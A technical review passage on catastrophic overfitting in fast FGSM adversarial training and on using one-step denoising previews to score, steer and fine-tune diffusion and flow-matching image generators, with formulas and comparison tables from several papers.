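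The accounts mostly describe different parts of the same event, in which the attack weakens, the network uses information in the weakened attack, and the loss does little to move the network back to its earlier state. The accounts differ on whether training pushes the network into this state or fails to keep it out. The random-label and penalty experiments support the first explanation, at least for plain FGSM training, because they identify something the network gains from the collapse.

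### Repairs and their limits

Wong and colleagues start each FGSM step from a random change within the limit. This raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from zero to 44%, or to 46% with a step size of 10/255. With a step size of 16/255, the collapse returned. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the changes more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that they helped mainly by making the total change smaller on average. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 did almost as well as random starts, at 45.4% against 45.6%. Random starts also failed once the limit reached 10/255. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that random starts help the network recover when a collapse begins. In its experiments, plain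 FGSM training also recovered if the program switched to PGD for a few batches at that point.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own fix, GradAlign, penalizes differences between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point nearby, which keeps the loss close to linear. It makes FGSM training about three times slower. They report no collapse even at 32/255, but training collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs with GradAlign at 16/255.

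In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) change the shape of the limit. They trace the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few colour values, because FGSM turns these gradients into equally large changes to every value. Their method gives less weight to the small entries of such gradients.

Consistency terms penalize differences between the network's outputs for the original picture and the attacked one. Pan combines two such terms with a reset. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out pictures. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged ones.

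*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training schedule. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of four attacks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Pan's later results use the same protocol.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
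| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| Random starts | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| NuAT (a consistency term) | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| Pan's consistency terms and reset | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint that does best under PGD-10. Several one-step methods beat PGD training without averaging, which scores only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, but PGD training with averaging is the fairer comparison. The best one-step methods match that version with about half the compute or less. NuAT's results show that success on one dataset can be a poor predictor of success on another.

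The reset accounts for less of Pan's result than the table might suggest. It never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the consistency terms produced those scores. On CIFAR-10 it triggered in one run of four, but without it two of the four runs collapsed and scored below 8%. The final score can also depend on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final score of 50.6%. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by an epoch, by which time the average had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

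Pan lists further limits. Four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run without the reset, accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out pictures stayed at 59% while accuracy under a 50-step attack on the test pictures fell to 26%, so that failure would not have triggered the reset. The reset also doesn't fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.3% with the reset, about the same as the benchmark's result without it.

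Training against a one-step attack can also be safe without any repair if the network is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, adapted robust pre-trained networks to new sets of pictures. Compared with PGD, plain FGSM took a quarter of the time and produced networks that were on average 0.39 points less robust at a limit of 4/255 and 1.39 points less robust at 8/255. When they trained every weight, the collapse became a problem at larger limits, but when they trained only the final layer, FGSM remained stable even at 32/255. They suggest that restricting which weights can change keeps the network from reaching the solution that weakens the attack.

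## Early previews of an image and how far they can be trusted

A one-step preview of an unfinished image takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already estimated the noise in the image. To make the preview, the sampling program removes all of the estimated noise instead of only part of it.

### The preview formula

Let x₀ be a clean picture, z random noise, and xₜ the noisy picture at time t. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, give the version for diffusion models, which learn from mixtures of the form

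xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · z

where αₜ is near 1 for an almost clean picture and near 0 for almost pure noise. Solving for x₀ and replacing the unknown z with the network's estimate ẑ gives the preview:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ẑ) / √αₜ

Flow-matching models use a simpler mixture, which Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, write as

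xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · z

with t running from 1 (noise) to 0 (clean). The network predicts the velocity v = z − x₀. Subtracting t·v from xₜ cancels the noise and leaves x₀, so the preview is

x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v

For example, if a colour value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. (Some papers define v in the opposite direction and add t·v instead. Savani and colleagues also print a version that uses the predicted noise, xₜ − t·ẑ, but it is correct only after division by 1 − t.)

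The example assumes that the network knows the exact velocity, which it can't, because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. Training penalizes the squared error of the prediction, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean. Since v equals (xₜ − x₀)/t, the mean velocity corresponds to the mean clean picture. An ideal preview is therefore the average of all the clean pictures compatible with the noisy state, weighted by their probability:

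x̂₀ = E[x₀ | xₜ]

For diffusion models, this result is Tweedie's formula. A real network only approximates the average.

### The score of an average

Suppose a finished picture is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the noisy state gives no information about which. The ideal preview is 0, a value the finished picture never takes. If the scoring rule is x², the preview scores 0 and every finished picture scores 1, so the gap is −1. If the rule is 1 − x², the scores are reversed and the gap is +1. Both gaps occur even though the network has made no mistake.

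In general, the score of an average is not the average of the scores:

R(E[x₀ | xₜ]) ≠ E[R(x₀) | xₜ]

For the rule x², the difference equals the variance of the possible outcomes, so it shrinks as the outcome becomes settled. In a flow model with these two outcomes, the ideal preview works out at tanh((1 − t)xₜ/t²). The table shows the preview for a noisy value of 0.5 at three times:

| Time t | Preview | Score under x² (finished picture: 1) | Score under 1 − x² (finished picture: 0) |
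|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Rules that reward contrast or sharp edges behave like x² and tend to score early previews too low, while rules that reward smoothness behave like 1 − x² and score them too high, as in the earlier example of JPEG compression.

Linear scoring rules are an exception, because the score of the average equals the average score. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) uses this to get the expected final score without running the network again. The preview's score can still be wrong for each individual picture. For example, under the rule R = x, the preview scores 0, which is the correct average, but every finished picture scores +1 or −1.

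Another way to avoid the error is to complete the picture several times from the same noisy state and score each ending. *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance* (2026) describes this for diffusion models that generate discrete tokens. The method exponentiates the scores, averages the results, and takes the logarithm, which gives more weight to high-scoring endings. In the two-outcome example, this gives the right score under both x² and 1 − x², but each ending takes extra computation.

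### Layout first, texture last

Savani and colleagues explain why some features of a picture become settled before others. Any picture is a sum of patterns of different spatial frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine texture. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the noise has equal energy at all of them. At frequency k, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

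((1 − t)/t)² / kᵃ

where a is a positive number that describes how quickly the picture's energy falls with frequency. If a is 2 and a broad shape is as strong as the noise at t = 0.5, a pattern nine times finer reaches that point only at t = 0.1.

Midway through generation, the final pictures that are still possible mostly have the objects in the same places but differ in fur, leaves and lettering. A preview that averages them keeps the layout but blurs the texture. A rule that checks whether a cat is to the left of a dog can work on such a preview, even though the preview is useless for judging the sharpness of the final image.

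Savani and colleagues scored previews for 256 prompts with PickScore, a reward model for human preference. The scores changed most in the early steps, which fits the idea that composition matters most to the final score, but they did not always rise. In two runs for the same prompt, one score dipped at t = 0.86 and the other fell sharply at t = 0.71, yet both final images scored about 0.90.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how early a preview becomes useful. *Keystone* (2026) replaces the usual reward models, which are trained on finished pictures, with a general model that answers questions about an image, such as how many objects it contains and where they are. This model judged positions from step-8 previews more accurately than ImageReward and HPS did from finished pictures.

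### How well previews predict final scores

*ImageReward* includes an early test with 40-step sampling, one prompt and several seeds. Up to step 15, every preview scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, some of the better pictures began to stand out, but the scores did not yet reliably predict final quality. From step 30, the scores generally distinguished good pictures from bad ones, so ReFL trains on previews from the last ten steps in that set-up.

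Previews with low early scores can still be informative, because the ranking of images can stay the same even if every score drops. Later studies that measured correlations found useful information at earlier steps. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) compared preview scores with final scores for three image models. The correlation rose quickly and stayed high, and it was higher for ImageReward than for HPS at most steps.

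*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) trains small networks, called probes, to predict the final score from the image model's internal activations instead of scoring a preview. For four image models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was already strong at t = 0.2, early in generation, and changed little up to t = 0.6. The activations may therefore contain information about the outcome that a reward model can't extract from a blurry preview.

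In *Know Your Step*, Yue, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a sampler that makes four one-step predictions and adds fresh noise between them. They compared scores at steps 2 and 3 with the score at step 4 over 1,000 training prompts. The correlations were 0.68 and 0.84 for PickScore, and 0.72 and 0.88 for CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

Correlations across prompts can overstate how well previews rank pictures for the same prompt. Some prompts are harder, and their pictures score low at every step. If differences between prompts account for 68% of the variance in both scores, the overall correlation is 0.68 even when the preview doesn't help predict which picture for a given prompt will turn out better. Even a correlation of 0.88 within a prompt would be below the 0.93 needed to guarantee an improvement from best-of-100 selection under the bound from Laidlaw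 and colleagues.

If users receive the eight-step pictures that Yue and colleagues also evaluate, the four-step picture is itself only an estimate.

A more direct test is to choose a picture by its preview and then score the finished version. *PreFLOP* (2026) does this with FLUX.1-dev, using eight seeds for each of 512 captions. It reports the chosen picture's final score on a scale where 0 is the average score of the eight finished pictures and 100 is the highest. If the average is 5 points and the highest is 7, choosing a picture with 6 points earns 50. *PreFLOP*'s previews, which need no training, did about as well as those from a model trained to make previews. *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews* also uses eight seeds per prompt, but compares the full ranking of the previews with that of the finished pictures.

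For methods that discard candidates early, the ranking at the top matters most. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* therefore also measures how often the program keeps the candidate that would become the best picture when it discards half of them, and how much the final score drops when it discards that candidate.

### Steering with the weights fixed

A developer can use preview scores to steer a single picture without training the model. This is called guidance. At each step, the program:

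1. makes a preview from the current noisy picture;
2. scores it with an existing network, such as a classifier;
3. uses backpropagation to find how the score would change if each value in the noisy picture changed;
4. nudges the picture in the direction that raises the score, and continues denoising.

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two ways to score an unfinished picture. A developer can train a new scoring network on noisy pictures, or apply an existing one to the preview. The second option needs no training, but it brings back the averaging error. If the goal is to make each finished picture more likely in proportion to exp(R(x₀)), the correct direction is

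∇ log E[exp(R(x₀)) | xₜ]

whereas guidance on a preview follows

∇ R(E[x₀ | xₜ])

In the two-outcome example under the rule 1 − x², every finished picture scores 0, so the correct gradient is zero. But at t = 0.5 and a noisy value of 0.5, the preview's gradient is about −1.28. Following this gradient moves the noisy value towards 0, where the outcome is least certain and the preview scores highest, but the finished picture still scores 0.

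Shen and colleagues identify a second problem, adversarial gradients, which raise a classifier's score through small changes that don't make the picture look more like the target. The researchers steered an image model towards "indigo bird" using ResNet-50, a classifier trained only on clean pictures. The loss could be low even when the resulting image did not show an indigo bird.

One experiment isolated the gradients by applying 1,000 gradient steps from a classifier to random backgrounds, without an image model. Gradients from a classifier trained on noisy pictures produced recognizable birds, but those from ResNet-50 did not.

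The proposed explanation is that noise smooths the classifier. If a loss never exceeds C in absolute value, averaging it over random noise with standard deviation σ limits its Lipschitz constant to about 0.8 · C/σ. This guarantee doesn't apply to a classifier trained only on clean pictures.

This failure is partly reward error, because the classifier misjudges previews in the last few steps, when they are almost identical to the finished picture.

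As a partial remedy, Shen and colleagues average the gradient over randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly masked copies of the preview. With ten such changes, ResNet-50's gradients began to show the target's colour and shape. They combined this with an adaptive step size and tested text guidance on an ImageNet model. The finished pictures had a CLIP score of 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. They scored the pictures with a larger version of CLIP than the one used for steering, so that pictures that merely exploited the smaller version's flaws would score less well. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the averaging from that of the step size.

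### Looking several steps ahead

Better gradients don't help much if the preview differs from the sampler's final picture. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of steering towards a particular face. If the preview is blurry, a face-recognition network can't extract accurate features from it, so the guidance is inaccurate too.

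One remedy is to reach the preview in n steps instead of one. This follows a single path to a plausible finished picture, so it avoids much of the averaging in a one-step preview. In the two-outcome example, a good several-step estimate is close to +1 or −1, and both x² and 1 − x² score it correctly. But if the real sampler adds fresh randomness, the finished picture may still be the other outcome.

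Pan and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion towards the style of a reference picture. With four-step estimates, the style loss of the finished pictures was 386.6, compared with 482.7 for an earlier method based on one-step previews. In a separate test that varied the number of steps per estimate, the loss no longer fell noticeably beyond four. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so they suggest using more steps early on and switching to one-step previews once these are close to the final picture.

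Another option is a flow map, a network trained to jump straight to the point where the sampler's path would end. Unlike an ordinary one-step preview, an ideal flow map returns one specific picture instead of an average. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, trained one from FLUX.1-dev in about four hours on eight GPUs. They tested it on 600 prompts, with one model scoring the previews during steering and a different one judging the finished pictures:

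| Method | Average share of criteria met | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.78% | 180 |
| Selection from 256 finished pictures | 73.75% | 11,520 |
| Steering on one-step previews | 72.90% | 11,520 |
| Steering on a one-step flow map | 74.86% | 3,840 |
| Steering on a two-step flow map | 75.55% | 6,720 |

Steering with ordinary previews did slightly worse than selecting from finished pictures with the same amount of compute. Sabour and colleagues attribute this to the blur in early previews, which makes the gradients unhelpful. In another test, the score rewarded black pixels in a masked part of the picture. Steering with ordinary previews darkened the masked area without consistently moving the objects out of it, while steering with the flow map moved them out.

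Extra steps of an ordinary sampler did not improve Sabour and colleagues' score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. One-step previews and four-step estimates both scored 0.75, although the four-step estimates took four times as many network evaluations. The flow map scored 0.79. These results don't directly contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who measured the same style loss they used for steering, whereas GenEval is an independent test. But they do suggest that a lower steering loss may not carry over to other measures of quality.

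*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* makes a similar comparison for methods that steer by selection. Feynman–Kac steering generates several pictures at once, and at intervals it copies those with high-scoring previews and drops others. Using Stable Diffusion XL with four pictures at a time and one-step previews, it scored 61.4 out of 100 on GenEval. Choosing the best of four finished pictures scored 63.0 with the same number of network evaluations. Replacing the one-step previews with short continuations and adapting the strength of selection raised the score to 69.4, with 16% more evaluations. The blur in one-step previews may not explain all of the difference, since copied pictures share a partly finished state and often end up looking alike.

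### Steering on finished pictures

Some methods steer a fixed model without using previews. They adjust the random noise that the sampler starts from, and often the noise it adds later, to raise the finished picture's score. They are a useful control because the program can score the same picture that the user receives.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In each of 50 rounds, the program ran all 100 sampling steps, scored the resulting image and adjusted the noise. When the score rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost completely black pictures without the white cat the prompt asked for. With an aesthetic score, a prompt for a fly produced a high-scoring picture without a fly. When the score rewarded JPEG compression, the picture became nearly blank.

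These are reward errors, so a black or blank picture from guidance on previews is evidence of a gap only if the preview also scores higher than the finished picture.

DNO limits how far the noise can move from typical random noise, but Zhai and colleagues show that small changes in the noise can produce very different pictures. Their method, MIRA, instead penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has moved from what the model would normally produce. By a standard measure, that distance was 0.281 for DNO's pictures and 0.063 for MIRA's. MIRA reached lower aesthetic scores than DNO, but in a study with 100 participants, people preferred its pictures in 80.3% of comparisons. With Stable Diffusion XL and HPS as the score, they preferred MIRA's pictures in 55.75% of comparisons.

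## Fine-tuning image generators on previews

Guidance on a preview affects one picture. Fine-tuning on previews changes the model's weights, so anything the score wrongly favours can show up in every picture the model makes afterwards. The best-known method is ReFL, which *ImageReward* sets out as a loop:

1. Update the weights with the model's original training loss, using captioned pictures.
2. Start from random noise and denoise to a randomly chosen late step, without tracking gradients.
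3. Run the network once more, this time tracking gradients, and predict the finished picture in one jump.
4. Decode the prediction into pixels and score it.
5. Send the gradient of the score back through that single run of the network and update the weights.

In flow-matching notation the preview is x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v_θ(xₜ). The program treats xₜ as a constant, so the weights affect the score only through the last run of the network:

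∂x̂₀/∂θ = −t · ∂v_θ(xₜ)/∂θ

The first experiments, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, used half of each batch of 128 examples for the original training loss, which helps keep the model from overfitting to the reward.

The gradient covers one step, but the network uses the same weights at every step, so the update affects every step. Clark and colleagues tested this with a version of DRaFT that sends the gradient through only the last of 50 steps. They started generating pictures with the original weights and switched to the trained weights partway. The pictures changed substantially only if they used the trained weights for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, so training had altered steps that the gradient never reached.

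ReFL improved finished pictures in its first evaluation. People preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to the original model's in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 prompts from real users, and in 58.5% on 90 prompts designed to be difficult.

### Which picture is scored and which steps change

DRaFT-LV, the most efficient version of DRaFT, scores the finished picture and updates only the last step. It then adds a little noise back to the finished picture, usually twice, repeats the last step on each noisy copy, and adds up the gradients of all the scores, which reduces the variance of the update. The copies make training about twice as fast and add about 10% to the computation. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that the denoised copies are one-step predictions, but at the last step so little noise remains that they should be almost identical to the finished picture. It also proposes adding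 more noise so that the method can train earlier steps, though this would make the predictions blurrier.

DRTune, from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reaches early steps by leaving out part of the gradient. A typical sampler computes each state from the one before:

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ · xₜ + bₜ · ε_θ(xₜ, t) + cₜ · ε

where ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, ε is fresh random noise, and aₜ, bₜ and cₜ are fixed numbers. The state xₜ affects the next one directly, through aₜ, and indirectly, as the network's input. DRTune ignores the indirect effect during backpropagation. A change at an early step then reaches the end through multiplication by known constants, without a long chain of network derivatives that can explode. The program updates several equally spaced steps at once, and about a tenth of the total worked well.

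The paper's abstract describes DRTune as supervising the final image, but its algorithm copies ReFL's early stop and usually scores a preview. That makes it a useful comparison, because it combines a preview with updates to early steps. Wu and colleagues gave each method two hours on four GPUs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then scored the resulting models' pictures for 400 prompts. They did this for seven scoring rules, three of which appear here:

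| Method | Picture scored in training | Steps updated | HPS × 100 (higher is better) | JPEG error (lower is better) | Asymmetry (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, last 10 steps | Preview | One, at random | 39.18 | 0.0057 | 0.751 |
| ReFL, last 20 steps | Preview | One, at random | 39.43 | 0.0043 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | Finished picture and re-noised copies | The last | 39.02 | 0.0088 | 0.765 |
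| DRaFT-10 | Finished picture | The last ten | 37.62 | 0.0073 | 0.725 |
| DRTune | Preview | Five, equally spaced | 40.63 | 0.0038 | 0.055 |

The JPEG column is relevant to exploitation because blurry previews compress well. A model trained on previews could therefore raise its training score while its finished pictures stay hard to compress. There was no visible sign of this. ReFL's finished pictures compressed with less error than those of either DRaFT version, and ReFL did better with previews from the last 20 steps than from the last ten. It also beat DRaFT-LV on all seven rules when it used the last 20 steps. One reason may be that ReFL stops each picture early and so fits more updates into two hours.

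Clark and colleagues instead gave each method the same number of updates, 10,000. The HPS score of finished pictures rose from 0.270 to 0.343 with ReFL and to 0.347 with the version of DRaFT that updates only the last step. ReFL, which scores previews, achieved about 95% of the gain that this version achieved by scoring finished pictures. DRaFT-LV reached 0.354. Liang and colleagues later tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found the reverse order, with 0.383 for ReFL and 0.351 for DRaFT-LV. Training on late previews evidently lowers the HPS score only slightly, and the choice of steps to update can matter more.

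Asymmetry is the difference between a picture and its mirror image, divided by the spread of its pixel values. Only DRTune reduced it much, because symmetry depends on the layout, which the model sets early. ReFL and DRaFT-LV can score asymmetry accurately from a late preview, but they fail to reduce it much because their gradients reach only steps at which the layout is already fixed.

Another way to train early steps is to score only what an early preview can show. *RFSR* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models that sharpen low-resolution pictures. During the first 40% of steps, it compares only the broad shapes in the preview with those in the true picture. It applies learned quality scores in the last 20% of steps, when texture is forming.

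### Rebuilding a picture from known noise

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, make early previews more accurate with a method called Direct-Align. The program first generates a finished picture x₀ and mixes it with noise ε that it has drawn itself:

xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε

Here αₜ and σₜ are the amounts of picture and noise. Since the program knows ε, it could subtract the noise and recover x₀ exactly, but the network would then play no part and there would be nothing to train. Direct-Align therefore lets the network estimate a small amount of the noise, Δσ, and uses the known noise for the rest:

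x̂₀ = (xₜ − Δσ · ε_θ(xₜ) − (σₜ − Δσ) · ε) / αₜ

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

x̂₀ = x₀ + (Δσ/αₜ) · (ε − ε_θ(xₜ))

An ordinary preview multiplies the network's error by σₜ/αₜ, while the method of Shen and colleagues multiplies it by Δσ/αₜ. If the picture is 95% noise (σₜ = 0.95 and αₜ = 0.05), the ordinary factor is 19. With Δσ = 0.025, one of the values they illustrate, their factor is 0.5. Their rebuilt pictures show the coarse structure when only 5% of the denoising is complete, and are almost indistinguishable from the original at 25%.

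The rebuilt picture is accurate mostly because it reuses x₀, which the program generated before it began to track gradients. The gradient therefore shows how one noise estimate affects the rebuilt picture, but not how it would change the sampler's later steps. Direct-Align also gives late steps less weight to limit reward hacking.

The same team's full method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), also changes the reward. SRPO scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, whereas HPS uses a single text. One version includes words for a desired quality, such as realism, and the other includes words for an unwanted quality. The reward is the first score minus the second. Shen and colleagues report that HPS favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones, and ImageReward overexposed areas. Such a bias raises both scores, so the subtraction cancels most of it.

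### A human evaluation on FLUX

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPS as the reward model for each. Five annotators then rated the pictures for each of 500 prompts, 125 from each of four categories. They judged how well a picture matched its prompt, its realism, its detail and its aesthetics, on a scale of excellent, good, pass and fail. The HPS scores come from finished pictures for 3,200 prompts from the same benchmark.

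| Method | HPS | Excellent realism | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

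Although ReFL trained on previews, the HPS score of its finished pictures rose from 0.289 to 0.298, so the gains in the preview score carried over at least in part. But annotators rated fewer of the finished pictures excellent. This mismatch between HPS scores and annotators' ratings of finished pictures is reward error. DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores finished pictures, showed the same mismatch. Its HPS score rose to 0.297, but its share of excellent pictures fell to 3.7%.

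Direct-Align's more accurate previews raised the share only from ReFL's 3.1% to 3.9%. With one picture per prompt, each model received 2,500 ratings, so the difference is about 20 ratings and could be chance. Adding SRPO's reward raised the share by another 25.5 points, which is far too large a gain to be chance. In this experiment, improving the reward mattered much more than improving the previews.

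The design can't show exactly how much the more accurate previews and SRPO's reward each contributed. Direct-Align differs from ReFL in the accuracy of its previews, the steps it trains and the weight it gives them. It also raised HPS less, so it may have done less harm simply because it optimized less. SRPO trained for a third of the time, and its reward can target realism, which the annotators were asked to judge. No run combined SRPO's reward with ReFL's ordinary previews. The closest test removed early steps from training, which made the method resemble ReFL, and the pictures became less realistic and more oversaturated. Accurate early previews may therefore help more once the reward is better.

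DRaFT-LV, which scores nearly finished pictures, lost only 0.6 points. This fits the idea that previews caused some of ReFL's decline, but DRaFT-LV also updates only the last step, and the team wrote its own versions of both methods. The runs were also mild. When Liang and colleagues trained FLUX with ReFL, the HPS score rose from 0.308 to 0.385, more than eight times the gain here. A gap that is harmless in a mild run could still matter in a stronger one.

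Shen and colleagues also tested when reward hacking arises by training Direct-Align on PickScore using only the first quarter of the noise levels, only the last quarter, or all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators picked the picture that looked most oversaturated, overly smooth or lacking in detail. They most often picked pictures from the model trained on the last quarter. Previews are most accurate there, so blurry previews can't be the main cause. More likely, reward hacking arises because late steps control texture and PickScore gives smooth pictures higher scores. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary early previews, because Direct-Align makes even its early previews accurate.

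Reward error also affects methods that score finished pictures. When Clark and colleagues trained on an aesthetic score, the pictures improved at first, but the model eventually produced almost the same high-scoring picture every time. *You Only Look One Step* (2025), which scores the finished picture and shortens only the gradient, also reports a loss of diversity. Clark and colleagues had some success scaling down the weight changes after training. When they trained a model on HPS and tested it on PickScore, this worked better than stopping early or penalizing distance from the original model.

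### Leaps with the finished picture as the score

ReFL and DRTune shorten both the generation and the gradient. LeapAlign, from Liang and colleagues, shortens only the gradient. The program runs the sampler to the end and keeps the states along the way. It then picks two random times, k and j, with k earlier in generation and therefore larger, and makes two large jumps:

- from xₖ to time j: x̂ⱼ = xₖ − (k − j) · v_θ(xₖ)
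- from xⱼ to the finished picture: x̂₀ = xⱼ − j · v_θ(xⱼ)

Each jump lands near the state that the sampler actually reached, but not exactly on it. LeapAlign corrects this with what it calls a latent connector:

x₀ = x̂₀ + stop-gradient(x₀ − x̂₀)

The two x̂₀ terms cancel, so the reward model receives the real finished picture. During backpropagation the program treats the bracket as a constant, so the gradient flows through x̂₀ and the jump that produced it. A second connector does the same at time j. The resulting gradient of the picture has three terms:

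∂x₀/∂θ = −j · ∂v_θ(xⱼ)/∂θ − (k − j) · ∂v_θ(xₖ)/∂θ + α · j(k − j) · ∂v_θ(xⱼ)/∂xⱼ · ∂v_θ(xₖ)/∂θ

The first two terms are the separate effects of the two jumps. The third, the nested gradient, describes how a change in the first jump alters the network's prediction in the second. DRTune drops this kind of term. LeapAlign keeps it but multiplies it by α, usually 0.3, because at full strength it makes the gradients too large.

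A one-number example shows how the score can be exact while the gradient is not. Suppose that the velocity is θ · x, that θ is 1, and that the starting noise is also 1. A sampler with very small steps ends at about 0.368, and the true slope of that result with respect to θ is −0.368. If the score is the finished number itself, LeapAlign scores 0.368, whereas a preview from halfway would score 0.303. With jumps from time 1 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0, LeapAlign's gradient is

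−0.303 − 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ −0.73

This has the right sign but is twice the true size. In a model with billions of weights, the direction can also be wrong. Such an error is a bias in the update, not a gap. The program records the scores of finished pictures, so any decline in them would be visible during training.

LeapAlign reduces this error by giving less weight to inaccurate jumps. If dⱼ and d₀ are the average distances between the predicted and real states at times j and 0, the weight is

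w = 1 / (max(dⱼ, 0.1) + max(d₀, 0.1))

In the example, jumping via time 0.5 gives a weight of 4.8. Jumping from 1 to 0.1 lands much further from the real path, and the weight falls to 2.5. The program treats the weight w as a constant during backpropagation, because otherwise training could lower the loss by making the jumps less accurate.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX for 300 rounds with HPS as the reward, then tested it with four pictures for each of 400 prompts. Its HPS score reached 0.409, compared with 0.388 for DRTune and 0.386 for DRaFT-LV. After separate training on prompts about objects and their arrangement, the GenEval score rose from 0.654 to 0.742, while DRTune reached 0.710. The share of correct pictures rose from 19.5% to 30.3% for positions and from 45.3% to 66.0% for matching attributes to the right objects. Counting improved less, to 72.5%, slightly below DRaFT-LV.

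They also changed one part of the method at a time:

- **Picture scored:** scoring the preview from the second jump did worse than scoring the finished picture, even with the same weighting of jumps.
- **Nested gradient:** removing it lowered the HPS score only to 0.406, still well above DRTune. Keeping it at full strength also did worse than α = 0.3.
- **Number of jumps:** two did better than one, and a third used more memory without improving the result. Even one jump beat ReFL and DRTune.
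- **Weighting:** measuring the distance at both times did better than measuring it at one, and either did better than no weighting.
- **Range of times:** choosing k and j from the whole of generation gave a higher GenEval score than choosing them from the second half.

The first of these is the most direct test of the gap among these methods, because it changes the picture that the reward model receives without changing the gradient's path. But the evaluation used only automatic judges. LeapAlign's pictures also scored higher on reward models not used in training, such as HPSv3 and PickScore, which rules out some forms of overfitting to HPS but not errors that the reward models share. The human evaluation on FLUX showed that people can like pictures less as HPS rises.

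### Scoring without decoding

Many image and video generators denoise a compressed representation, called a latent, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels. For video, backpropagation through the decoder can take more memory than a GPU has. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid the decoder by training a reward model to score noisy latents.

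One reward model reuses the first eight blocks of Wan2.1, a video generator. Professional annotators labelled the motion in generated videos as acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers then added a random amount of noise to each video's latent and trained the reward model to predict the label. It averaged 84.2% accuracy across all noise levels, compared with 78.8% for VideoAlign, a reward model that uses decoded videos. To fine-tune the generator, the training procedure denoises a latent to a random point, runs one step with gradients, and scores the unfinished latent. It alternates these updates with ordinary training on real videos.

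A network trained to predict labels from noisy latents estimates the average reward of the finished pictures that could result, E[R(x₀) | xₜ]. It therefore avoids the error that comes from scoring a preview, which is an average of those pictures, with a reward model made for finished ones.

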